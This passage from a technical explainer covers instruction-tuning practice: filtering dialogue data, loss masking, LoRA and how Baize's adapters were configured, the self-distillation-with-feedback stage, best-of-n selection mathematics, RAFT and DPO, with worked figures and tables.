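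Selecting only for quality can also change the mix of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues took about 100,000 examples each from the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk collections and kept about 80,000 with the best ratings. Requests for information made up 12% of the selected data, compared with 25% of the Tülu 3 sample and 20% of the SmolTalk sample. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the selected data scored 48.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, while models trained on the unfiltered samples scored 50.6% and 52.4%. They then relaxed the thresholds to restore about 3,000 examples from underrepresented categories, and the score rose to 51.2%.

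The relaxed recipe kept 808,000 examples from the full collections. The model trained on them averaged 51.6% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for all of SmolTalk and 50.3% for all of the Tülu 3 data. The gain over SmolTalk is tiny, so the main benefit is training on 27% fewer examples.

### Testing whether the dialogue reached its goal

A dialogue can be polite, coherent and well formatted without accomplishing what the user wanted. Ulmer and colleagues tested filters to remove such dialogues, using two chat models from MosaicML. A 30-billion-parameter model played a client, and a 7-billion-parameter model played an agent serving that client. The characters came from a fantasy role-playing dataset, so a ghost might ask a doctor for a fever remedy or a thief might buy a longsword.

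Each agent character had three workflows, with four, six and seven questions. A program turned each workflow into a graph whose nodes were the agent's questions and whose edges were the expected replies. For example, an agent selling a longsword asks what kind the client wants and then what the budget is. A client with 100 gold coins gets the sword, while one with 10 is offered a dagger. After each client reply, the client model chose the closest expected reply, and the program gave the agent the next question. If no expected reply was close, the agent improvised.

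To count completed steps, the program used ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of the agent's lines overlapped with the workflow's questions. A step counted if the overlap passed a fixed threshold. This method misses paraphrases and steps taken out of order, but on 50 hand-labelled dialogues, its estimate of the share of the workflow completed correlated with the human count at 0.67. It can also give a helpful agent a low score. The clients got what they wanted in 28 of the 50 dialogues, although the average dialogue completed only 37% of its workflow.

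The researchers generated about 9,000 dialogues, filtered them in different ways, and fine-tuned the agent for one pass over each filtered set. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The client model stayed unchanged. Each resulting agent then took part in 100 new dialogues.

| Training data | Share of dialogues kept | Average steps completed | New dialogues that reached an ending |
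| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original agent) | – | 2.15 | 26% |
| All dialogues | 100% | 2.22 | 29% |
| Random selection | 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| Dialogues that had ended | 26% | 2.22 | 26% |
| At least 4 steps | 18% | 2.30 | 27% |
| At least 5 steps | 8% | 2.41 | 32% |
| At least 6 steps | 2% | 2.11 | 22% |
| Best 10% by share of workflow completed | 10% | 2.37 | 30% |
| Best 5% | 5% | 2.54 | 36% |
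| Best 1% | 1% | 2.31 | 29% |

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the examples but leaves fewer of them. The best 5% was about 450 dialogues and the best 1% about 90. The smaller set scored higher on the researchers' own measure of completeness, so its worse result is most likely due to its size. The differences are uncertain because the random selections alone varied by about 0.10 steps between runs, and each of the other filters had only one run. But both ways of counting progress showed the same rise and fall, which makes the pattern more believable.

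Generating more dialogues can avoid the trade-off, since the best 1% of 45,000 would again be 450. Improving the prompts can achieve the same with less computation. Ulmer and colleagues estimate that better prompting raised the usable share of their dialogues from 1–5% to 5–20%.

Strict filtering is also less risky when the original pool is large. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, the strictest filter reduced a pool of about 2.1 million SFT examples to 1.15 million. The model trained on the remaining examples averaged 68.8 over six benchmarks. A model trained with a looser filter, which kept 1.83 million examples, averaged 68.0 but scored two points higher on a mathematics test.

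Ulmer and colleagues used the same wording match to select the training dialogues and to score the trained agents, so their automatic results are partly circular. They therefore asked nine people to rate 100 dialogues, 20 from each of five versions of the agent, with two ratings per dialogue. The raters agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

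The raters confirmed the benefit of keeping the best 5% of dialogues, giving better ratings on five of the six questions. They did not confirm a benefit from keeping dialogues with at least five steps. The agent trained on those dialogues had completed more steps than the original agent, but people rated it no better, or worse, for success, following the workflow and overall quality. In one dialogue it started well, then returned to its opening question and got stuck in a loop. Part of the reason may be that a fixed number of steps favours dialogues with long workflows.

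All of these were task dialogues. Most open conversations have no list of steps to count, and the researchers expected their agent to lose some general conversational ability. The experiment therefore can't show how strict a filter for open conversations should be.

### Comparison with random selection

A filter should at least beat a random sample of the same size, but many do not. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that no method it tested consistently beat random selection by more than one point on large, varied instruction sets. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found in *Chasing Random* that selecting the data can cost more than training on all of it.

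In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods for choosing 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Random selection balanced across the sources averaged 47.5 on seven tests. Only two methods did better, and the best scored 50.9. Both used embeddings to find examples that resembled sample questions from the target tasks, so they selected for relevance rather than quality.

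The most informative recent experiment for self-chat used Baize's dialogues. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) selected 10,000 of 54,456 dialogues in several ways and fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter chat models on each selection. Their method, MDS, first averages the embeddings of the user's questions in each dialogue and uses the averages to sort the dialogues into 1,000 groups by subject. It then keeps half of each group, favouring typical dialogues that differ from those already chosen.

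A language model then checks whether each answer has the form the question calls for, such as steps for a repair. It also lists the people, places and things in each answer. An answer's score is the share of these that the user has mentioned plus the share that did not appear in earlier answers. For example, if an answer names four things, and the user has mentioned two of them while three did not appear in earlier answers, it scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. This rewards answers that stay on the subject without repeating earlier ones.

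GPT-4o scored the trained models from 0 to 10 on three sets of conversations. The first three columns of figures are for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each rank is a method's average position among ten alternatives across 12 measures, and lower is better.

| Training data | MT-Eval | ConsistentChat | TopDial | Average rank, Llama | Average rank, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.12 | 5.00 | 7.25 |
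| All dialogues | 8.09 | 8.42 | 6.61 | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| Random selection | 8.00 | 8.46 | 6.58 | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| Rules on length, repetition and vocabulary | 7.99 | 8.43 | 6.97 | 7.00 | 5.67 |
| One overall score from a judge | 8.05 | 8.44 | 6.90 | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| MDS | 8.16 | 8.52 | 7.12 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The simple rules did no better than random selection in the overall ranking, and a single score from a judge did only slightly better. MDS came first on most measures when results were averaged over five runs, but often by only about a tenth of a point. Training on all of Baize harmed the Llama model's performance on TopDial, whose conversations steer towards a target, and selecting dialogues with MDS only avoided that harm. The Qwen model scored lower on TopDial after training on any selection. Both models were already chat models trained on better data than Baize, so a base model might gain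 more.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o label faults in dialogues that MDS kept and other methods rejected, and in dialogues that other methods kept and MDS rejected. The dialogues MDS kept were less likely to drift off topic, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and less likely to contain unsupported statements, by 2.5 points. Contradictions were about as common in both groups. The researchers suspect this is because MDS favours longer, richer dialogues, which leave more room for subtle inconsistencies.

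## Fine-tuning a base model on the dialogues

Before training, a program joins the turns of each selected dialogue into one sequence of tokens. Developers decide which of the model's next-token predictions count towards the training error and how many of its weights may change.

### From dialogue to training sequence

The program usually starts the sequence with a short instruction, then adds a role marker before each turn and an end marker after each answer. In Baize, each role marker is the speaker's name between vertical bars inside square brackets, a pattern rare in ordinary writing.

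When LMSYS trained Vicuna, it masked the user's tokens, leaving them out of the training error, or loss. Xu and colleagues did the same for Baize v1.5. They mention masking only for that version, so they probably computed v1's loss on whole transcripts. They also trained v1.5 on longer answers, so comparing the two versions can't show how much masking helped.

For a sequence of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the masked loss is

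*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

*p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The mask *m*ₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others, and *M* is the number of assistant tokens. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the average is 0.34. Training adjusts the weights to lower this average.

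The table marks up a short dialogue with two questions and two answers. The token counts are illustrative.

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening instruction | 20 | 0 |
| User's marker and a question about how to clear an app's cache | 12 | 0 |
| Assistant's marker | 3 | 0 |
| Answer with the steps, then an end marker | 30 | 1 |
| User's marker and a question about whether this deletes any data | 14 | 0 |
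| Assistant's marker | 3 | 0 |
| Answer that it does not, then an end marker | 18 | 1 |

Only 48 of the 100 tokens count toward the loss, but the model still takes the other 52 as input. The second answer makes sense only after the second question, so the model learns to use the user's words as context without learning to generate them.

Every sequence also has a maximum length. A limit of 90 tokens would cut the last ten tokens of the second answer, including the end marker, and a limit of 80 would remove the whole answer. LMSYS divided long conversations into segments that fit, which keeps the later answers but can separate a question from the earlier text it refers to.

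Masks are easy to get wrong. A copy of Vicuna's training script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, counts tokens to find where each answer starts. If the count doesn't match the length of the sequence, the script prints a warning and masks the entire dialogue. Training continues, but the student learns nothing from that dialogue. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library of training tools, lists corrected formats for several model families. One correction moves the end marker into the assistant's part of the text so that it counts towards the loss. Without that, a student might learn to give good answers but not when to end them.

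A project may leave the user's tokens in the loss, for example to train a model that can write either side of a conversation. Raschka, who writes about training language models, considers this a practical starting point for a small dataset with a uniform format, because it uses every available token. He warns that the loss may then look low mainly because the model has learned to predict the repeated template text, so he recommends comparing the quality of answers to new prompts instead. Developers can also give the user's tokens a small weight instead of zero.

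### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For each one, the program must store a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and running averages that help set the size of the next update. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or more than 100 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Baize used Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB each.

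Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a method that avoids most of this storage. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. Each matrix *W*₀ turns an input vector *x* into an output *h* = *W*₀*x*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes *W*₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. Here *r* is the rank, which was 8 for Baize, so *A* reduces the input to eight numbers and *B* expands them into a correction to the output. The two matrices contain *r*(*d* + *k*) weights. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

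Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the product *BA* is zero and the student initially behaves exactly like the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither could change, because the gradient for each depends on the values in the other. With a random *A*, the first update can change *B*, and *A* can change once *B* is no longer zero. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, this initialization makes the effective size of the updates grow during training.

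Most software also multiplies *BA* by a constant divided by the rank. A product of rank *r* is a sum of *r* simpler products, and at the first step each one has the same expected update. Dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, so changing the rank barely affects how fast the model changes at the start of training. Developers can try a higher rank without searching for a new learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

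After training, developers can add *BA* to *W*₀ and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep the small matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it on top of the base model. Xu and colleagues released Baize v1 this way. For the later SDF stage, they trained a second set of LoRA matrices on top of the first.

### Which matrices Baize trained

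Xu and colleagues say they applied LoRA to all linear layers of LLaMA, meaning every matrix that plays the role of *W*₀ above. But they report 17.9 million trainable parameters for the 7-billion-parameter model, and they would get that number only if they left out one matrix in each transformer layer.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers. Each has four attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. The attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and the feed-forward matrices map between 4,096 and 11,008 dimensions.

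| Matrices in one layer | LoRA parameters at rank 8 |
| --- | --- |
| Attention: query, key and value | 3 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 196,608 |
| Feed-forward: gate, up and down | 3 × 8 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 362,496 |
| Total for six matrices | 559,104 |

Over 32 layers, this gives 17,891,328, which matches the reported figure. Including the fourth attention matrix, the output matrix, would raise the total to 19,988,480.

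The released files support the smaller count. The adapter in Project Baize's *baize-lora-7B* takes up 71.7 MB. At four bytes per number, six matrices per layer would need 71.6 MB and seven would need 80 MB. The same calculation fits the larger adapters in *baize-lora-13B* (112 MB) and *baize-lora-30B* (218 MB). The Hugging Face user couchpotato888, in *baize7bdollylora / adapter_config.json*, lists these six matrices for an adapter that appears to come from Baize's training script. Leaving out the seventh matrix probably made little difference to quality, but anyone who follows the paper's wording will train a slightly different model.

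### Settings and cost

The settings below for Baize v1 come from the paper and the instructions in Project Baize's *baize-LLm*. All three models used a batch size of 64, so the program updated the weights after every 64 examples. The maximum length was 512 tokens for v1 and 1,024 for v2.

| Size of Baize v1 | Learning rate | Trainable parameters | GPU hours | GPU memory used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
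| 7B | 0.0002 | 17.9 million | 9 | 26 GB |
| 13B | 0.0001 | 28.0 million | 16 | 25 GB |
| 30B | 0.00005 | 54.6 million | 36 | 42 GB |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a single A100. To save memory, they stored the frozen weights as 8-bit integers and processed each batch in parts of 32 examples for the 7B model, 16 for the 13B and 8 for the 30B. The 13B model used no more memory than the 7B because its batches were processed in smaller parts.

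Baize v1.5 took 32 GPU hours to train at 7B and 64 at 13B, on eight GPUs. Training time for the 7B model was 3.6 times that of v1, but the number of examples rose only from about 163,000 to 168,000, so the longer answers must account for most of the increase. Multiplying the number of dialogues by their average turns and answer lengths gives about 17 million answer tokens for v1 and 59 million for v1.5, if the paper measures length in tokens. That is 3.4 times as much text, close to the increase in training time. Longer answers from a paid teacher model therefore also raise the cost of training.

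LMSYS trained Vicuna without LoRA on eight A100s for a day, or about 192 GPU hours. It paid about $140 for the 7B model and $300 for the 13B, using cheap GPU time that the provider could reclaim at any moment. Vicuna's sequences were up to four times as long as those of Baize v1, so LoRA doesn't explain all of the difference in GPU hours between the two.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA can match full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size. For *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tülu 3's instruction data and on a reasoning dataset, with ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in each condition so that a poor choice wouldn't disadvantage either method. At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell almost exactly as fast as it did with full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it fell as fast at first and then slowed, and it slowed sooner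 the lower the rank.

The researchers attribute this to capacity. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, while memorizing typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. By those figures, the 7B Baize adapter could hold about 36 million bits, enough for v1's 17 million answer tokens but not for v1.5's 59 million. The student doesn't need to memorize every answer, so this overestimates the capacity needed, but a higher rank would have been a precaution for v1.5 that took little extra compute. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, tested LoRA on writing clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, rank 8 still matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind.

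LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices have adapters. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when both had about 250 million trainable parameters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier, similar result for LLaMA 7B, Baize's base model: adapters on only the query and value matrices fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. Xu and colleagues were therefore right to go beyond the attention matrices that Hu and colleagues had originally recommended adapting.

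A larger comparison found a small but consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. They measured validation loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The LoRA adapters were large (rank 64), and raising the rank further brought no benefit. The tasks were narrow and the training answers unusually consistent, so the gap could be larger for open conversation.

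Older results were less favourable to LoRA. According to the same review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 7B learned less with adapters of rank 16 and 64 than with full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction data, but not for further training on plain text. They also found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate, so an unsuitable rate can make it look worse than it is. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports the same problem when comparing versions of LoRA. All versions reached similar scores once the rate was tuned for each, although one needed a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

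Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, so two models that score the same on one benchmark may still differ on skills it doesn't test.

LoRA mainly saves memory, but it also needs less computation. For a square matrix of width *N*, full fine-tuning takes *N*² multiplications each for the forward pass, sending the error back to the previous layer, and computing the matrix's gradient. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6*Nr* multiplications for its own matrices, where *r* is their rank. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the total is 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

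For a dataset like Baize's, LoRA is the better choice, particularly on a single GPU. It also suits a developer who wants many specialized versions of one model, because a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and load a small adapter for each version. Full fine-tuning is better when the dataset exceeds what an adapter can hold, or when the student must learn from a large body of new text. It also works better with large batches. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch grew, and that a higher rank did not help.

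### Signs of trouble

Thinking Machines warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which typically needs a rate about ten times higher. O'Neill and colleagues found that it needed one about 33 times higher, perhaps partly because their runs were short. Their best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size. At 0.003, some runs became unstable, and the 8B Llama model sometimes ended up worse than before training. Baize used much lower rates, 0.0002 for its 7B model and 0.00005 for its 30B model. Longer runs need somewhat lower rates, but Baize's 30B model may still have learned less than it could have.

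**The student memorizes its training data.** The training loss then keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. O'Neill and colleagues saw validation loss worsen after about two passes through the data. Adding more examples lowered the loss but did not make further passes useful. Project Baize's model card for the 13B version of Baize v1 lists a single pass, which is below this limit.

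**Earlier skills get worse.** Validation loss on new dialogues doesn't measure this, so developers need to test the student on other tasks before and after training. In the same experiments, extra passes weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions without improving their work on the task itself. Even a single round of SFT can weaken earlier skills, as Graf and colleagues found with their synthetic conversations. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did. Mixing in examples of the older skills or stopping training earlier can also help.

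A well-trained model can still answer badly if the program that runs it uses the wrong chat template, with different role markers from those used in training. The model has learned to answer after one particular marker, and without it may continue the user's message or fail to stop. A base model has no such habit yet, so developers can choose any template for it. For a model that has already had chat training, PyPI's *Easy-to-use LLM fine-tuning framework*, a guide to a training tool, recommends that model's own template. A folder name could cause the error with Baize, because FastChat, the software from Vicuna's developers, recognized Baize only if the name of the folder with its weights included "baize". Before retraining a model that gives strange answers, developers should print the exact text it receives and compare it with a training example.

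## Training the model on its own best answers

Once a student model can converse, developers can train it further on the best of its own answers. Self-distillation with feedback (SDF), the second stage of Baize's training, is a simple way to do this.

### How SDF works

Xu and colleagues ran SDF once, starting from Baize v1.5. They took about 55,000 questions from Quora and sampled four answers to each from the student. Using a prompt adapted from Vicuna's evaluation, they showed ChatGPT each question with all four answers, presented as the work of four assistants, and asked it to rate the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. They kept only the answer that ChatGPT ranked first.

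For the training itself, they added a second pair of LoRA matrices to each layer:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x*

*W*₀ holds LLaMA's original weights, and *B*₁ and *A*₁ come from the earlier training on dialogues. All of these stay frozen, and only *B*₂ and *A*₂ change.

All the new information comes from choosing which answer to train on. Training on all four would change the student very little on average, because it already writes such answers in roughly those proportions.

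ChatGPT's criteria included level of detail, which favours long answers. Asked why Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Baize v1 wrote three sentences, while Baize v2 listed six factors and then repeated all six in a closing sentence. Some of this change may come from v1.5, which had already trained on longer answers.

SDF took 38 GPU hours for the 7B model and 76 for the 13B. Training v1.5 took slightly less time on three times as many examples, so the SDF figures probably include the time spent generating about 220,000 answers.

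### What selection can gain

Suppose a judge could rank every answer the student might give to a question from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with no ties. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so its average rank is 0.5. The best of *n* random answers ranks below *t* only if all *n* do, which has probability *t*ⁿ. The best answer's average rank is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.80 for four answers.

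The selected answer beats a single new answer from the original student the same fraction of the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a simple reason in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. If *n* + 1 answers are drawn, with *n* assigned to the model that selects and one to the model that doesn't, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The selecting model therefore has the best answer *n* times out of *n* + 1.

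Selection also shifts the student away from its earlier behaviour. Researchers measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They work out how many times more probable each answer has become, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the new model would give. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Keeping the best of *n* makes an answer of rank *t* *n* × *t*ⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. For *n* = 4, the very best answer becomes four times as probable and a middling one half as probable. The average logarithm is

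KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which for four answers is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats.

| Answers per question | Average rank, perfect judge | Shift (nats) | Gain in standard deviations, perfect judge | Average rank, judge right on 75% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.83 |

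The last two columns assume that answer quality follows a bell curve, and the last column assumes the same of the judge's errors. An accuracy of 75% is realistic, since the reward model trained in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched people's choices on 75% of pairs.

Going from four answers to sixteen quadruples the compute needed to generate them and raises the average rank by 0.14 with a perfect judge. With the 75% judge, sixteen answers reach 0.83, barely better than a perfect judge with four. A better judge can therefore raise the rank about as much as generating four times as many answers. Judge quality matters even more if the errors are systematic. If the judge prefers longer answers, for example, the student shifts just as far, but partly towards longer answers instead of better ones.

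Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are upper limits, because a model may give the same answer more than once. If a question has one good and one bad answer, each with a probability of a half, the best of four is the good one 15 times out of 16. The shift is then 0.46 nats, and the win rate is 0.72 because the original student often gives the good answer too. Selection does little for questions such as the capital of France, where the model nearly always gives the same reply, and it does nothing to correct an error that all four answers contain.

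These figures describe the selected answers. A student that trains on them only approximates them, so its own improvement is likely to be smaller.

### Speed and forgetting

Xu and colleagues state that SDF is three times faster than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they give no measurement. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. The student then generates answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the student's weights to increase the reward. PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the student, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. SDF can load one model at a time, and it needs no reward model when ChatGPT is the judge.

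The nearest measurement of training speed comes from experiments with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). The student writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the student is fine-tuned on the best. The process then repeats with the improved student. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B this way until the reward stopped rising, which took 5 hours with eight answers per prompt and 7 hours with 32. Their fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours, so RAFT was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, even though it updated every weight and PPO used LoRA. These RAFT runs took 10 to 18 rounds, so a single round, as in SDF, could easily be three times as fast as PPO, but would probably achieve less.

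Xu and colleagues also claim that SDF avoids catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier skills. They reason that the student's own answers are already probable, so the training loss is low and training can make fine adjustments. The mathematics partly supports this. Choosing the best of four answers gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original student is at most 0.64 nats, and such a small divergence suggests that most of the student's abilities survive.

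Baize's test results don't show what SDF contributed, because they compare LLaMA-13B only with Baize v2 13B, which went through both SFT and SDF. They include no scores for v1.5, which had only SFT. Between LLaMA and Baize v2, the score fell from 50.8 to 50.3 on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 78.9 to 77.1 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It rose from 39.9 to 48.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The two stages together therefore did little harm on these tests.

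Newer research on forgetting needs careful reading, because "self-distillation" now usually means something else. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as distillation in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, describe a typical current method. The student writes an answer, for example a program, and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model then reads the feedback and computes new probabilities for every token of that answer. Training brings the student's probabilities, computed without the feedback, closer to these:

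*L* = Σₜ KL( *p*(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) )

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the student's answer and *c* is the feedback. SDF trains on finished text instead of matching these probabilities, which *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) calls sequence distillation.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on programming problems. Matching token probabilities taught the new task with little forgetting, while SFT on successful answers from the model that had read the feedback taught it less and caused more forgetting. The feedback had made those answers less typical of the student than Baize's were, so SDF may do less damage. Matching token probabilities isn't always safe either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls it a "powerful yet fragile training signal".

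SDF probably causes less forgetting than SFT on another model's answers. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) notes that supervision from a model's own behaviour can reduce forgetting. LoRA can also reduce forgetting, and Baize used both SDF and LoRA, so even a full set of scores would not separate their effects.

### Using the rejected answers

SDF and RAFT both discard every answer except the best, and RAFT's results show that this can still work well. Dong and colleagues applied RAFT to a LLaMA-7B model that had been through SFT, which raised its average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 answers per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Each doubling therefore added less than 0.1. In 100 human comparisons between the 32-answer version and a PPO model, people preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties.

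A model can also be trained on another model's best answers. The same researchers trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker model, on its own best answers, and its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21. When they trained it on LLaMA-7B's best answers instead, the reward reached 0.74. A student model with access to a much stronger teacher may therefore gain more from the teacher's best answers than from its own.

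Discarding the rejected answers also discards information about what to avoid. DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses that information. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*. The probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]

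The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the rewards. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The model can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared scale, even though they may want different things.

RLHF looks for the student that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty, β times its KL divergence from a frozen reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around to express the reward through the probabilities:

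*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

π is the student, π₀ is the reference model, and *Z* is the rescaling factor. *Z* is far too expensive to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With *y*⁺ as the better answer and *y*⁻ as the worse, the loss for one pair is

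*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). At the start, the student and the reference model are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

Each update is larger when the student's implied rewards rank the worse answer above the better one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the student's output could break down without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, so the better answer can become less probable as long as the worse one's probability falls further.

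*Zephyr*, a 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, was an early open example. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 filtered UltraChat dialogues. They then built preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, scored by GPT-4. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random to keep the pairs varied and the task difficult. Training runs took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

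They also tested whether the pairs were necessary. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, and win rates against text-davinci-003 on the first version of AlpacaEval.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs instead | 7.00 | 86.1% |
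| DPO on the pairs without any SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |

Training on the top answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the same prompts improved it on MT-Bench. The improvement on AlpacaEval was too small to mean much. Without SFT, the model had trouble with the chat format and kept printing role markers after its answers.

This experiment's top answers came from other models, so it isn't a direct test of SDF. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and found that adding only a student's good answers did not help, whereas preference pairs did. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained Olmo 3 on a stronger model's answers. RAFT's gains show that selection alone can work, but DPO is the safer choice when developers already have the rejected answers.

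Yuan and colleagues also removed the separate judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, discarded ties and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write and score the answers.

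The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Average answer length rose from 1,092 to 2,552, which may explain part of the gain. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with people on 78.7% of pairs before the two rounds and 81.7% afterwards. It improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

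| Method | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | What happens to the rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDF | The student | ChatGPT | Discarded |
| RAFT | Usually the student | A reward model | Discarded |
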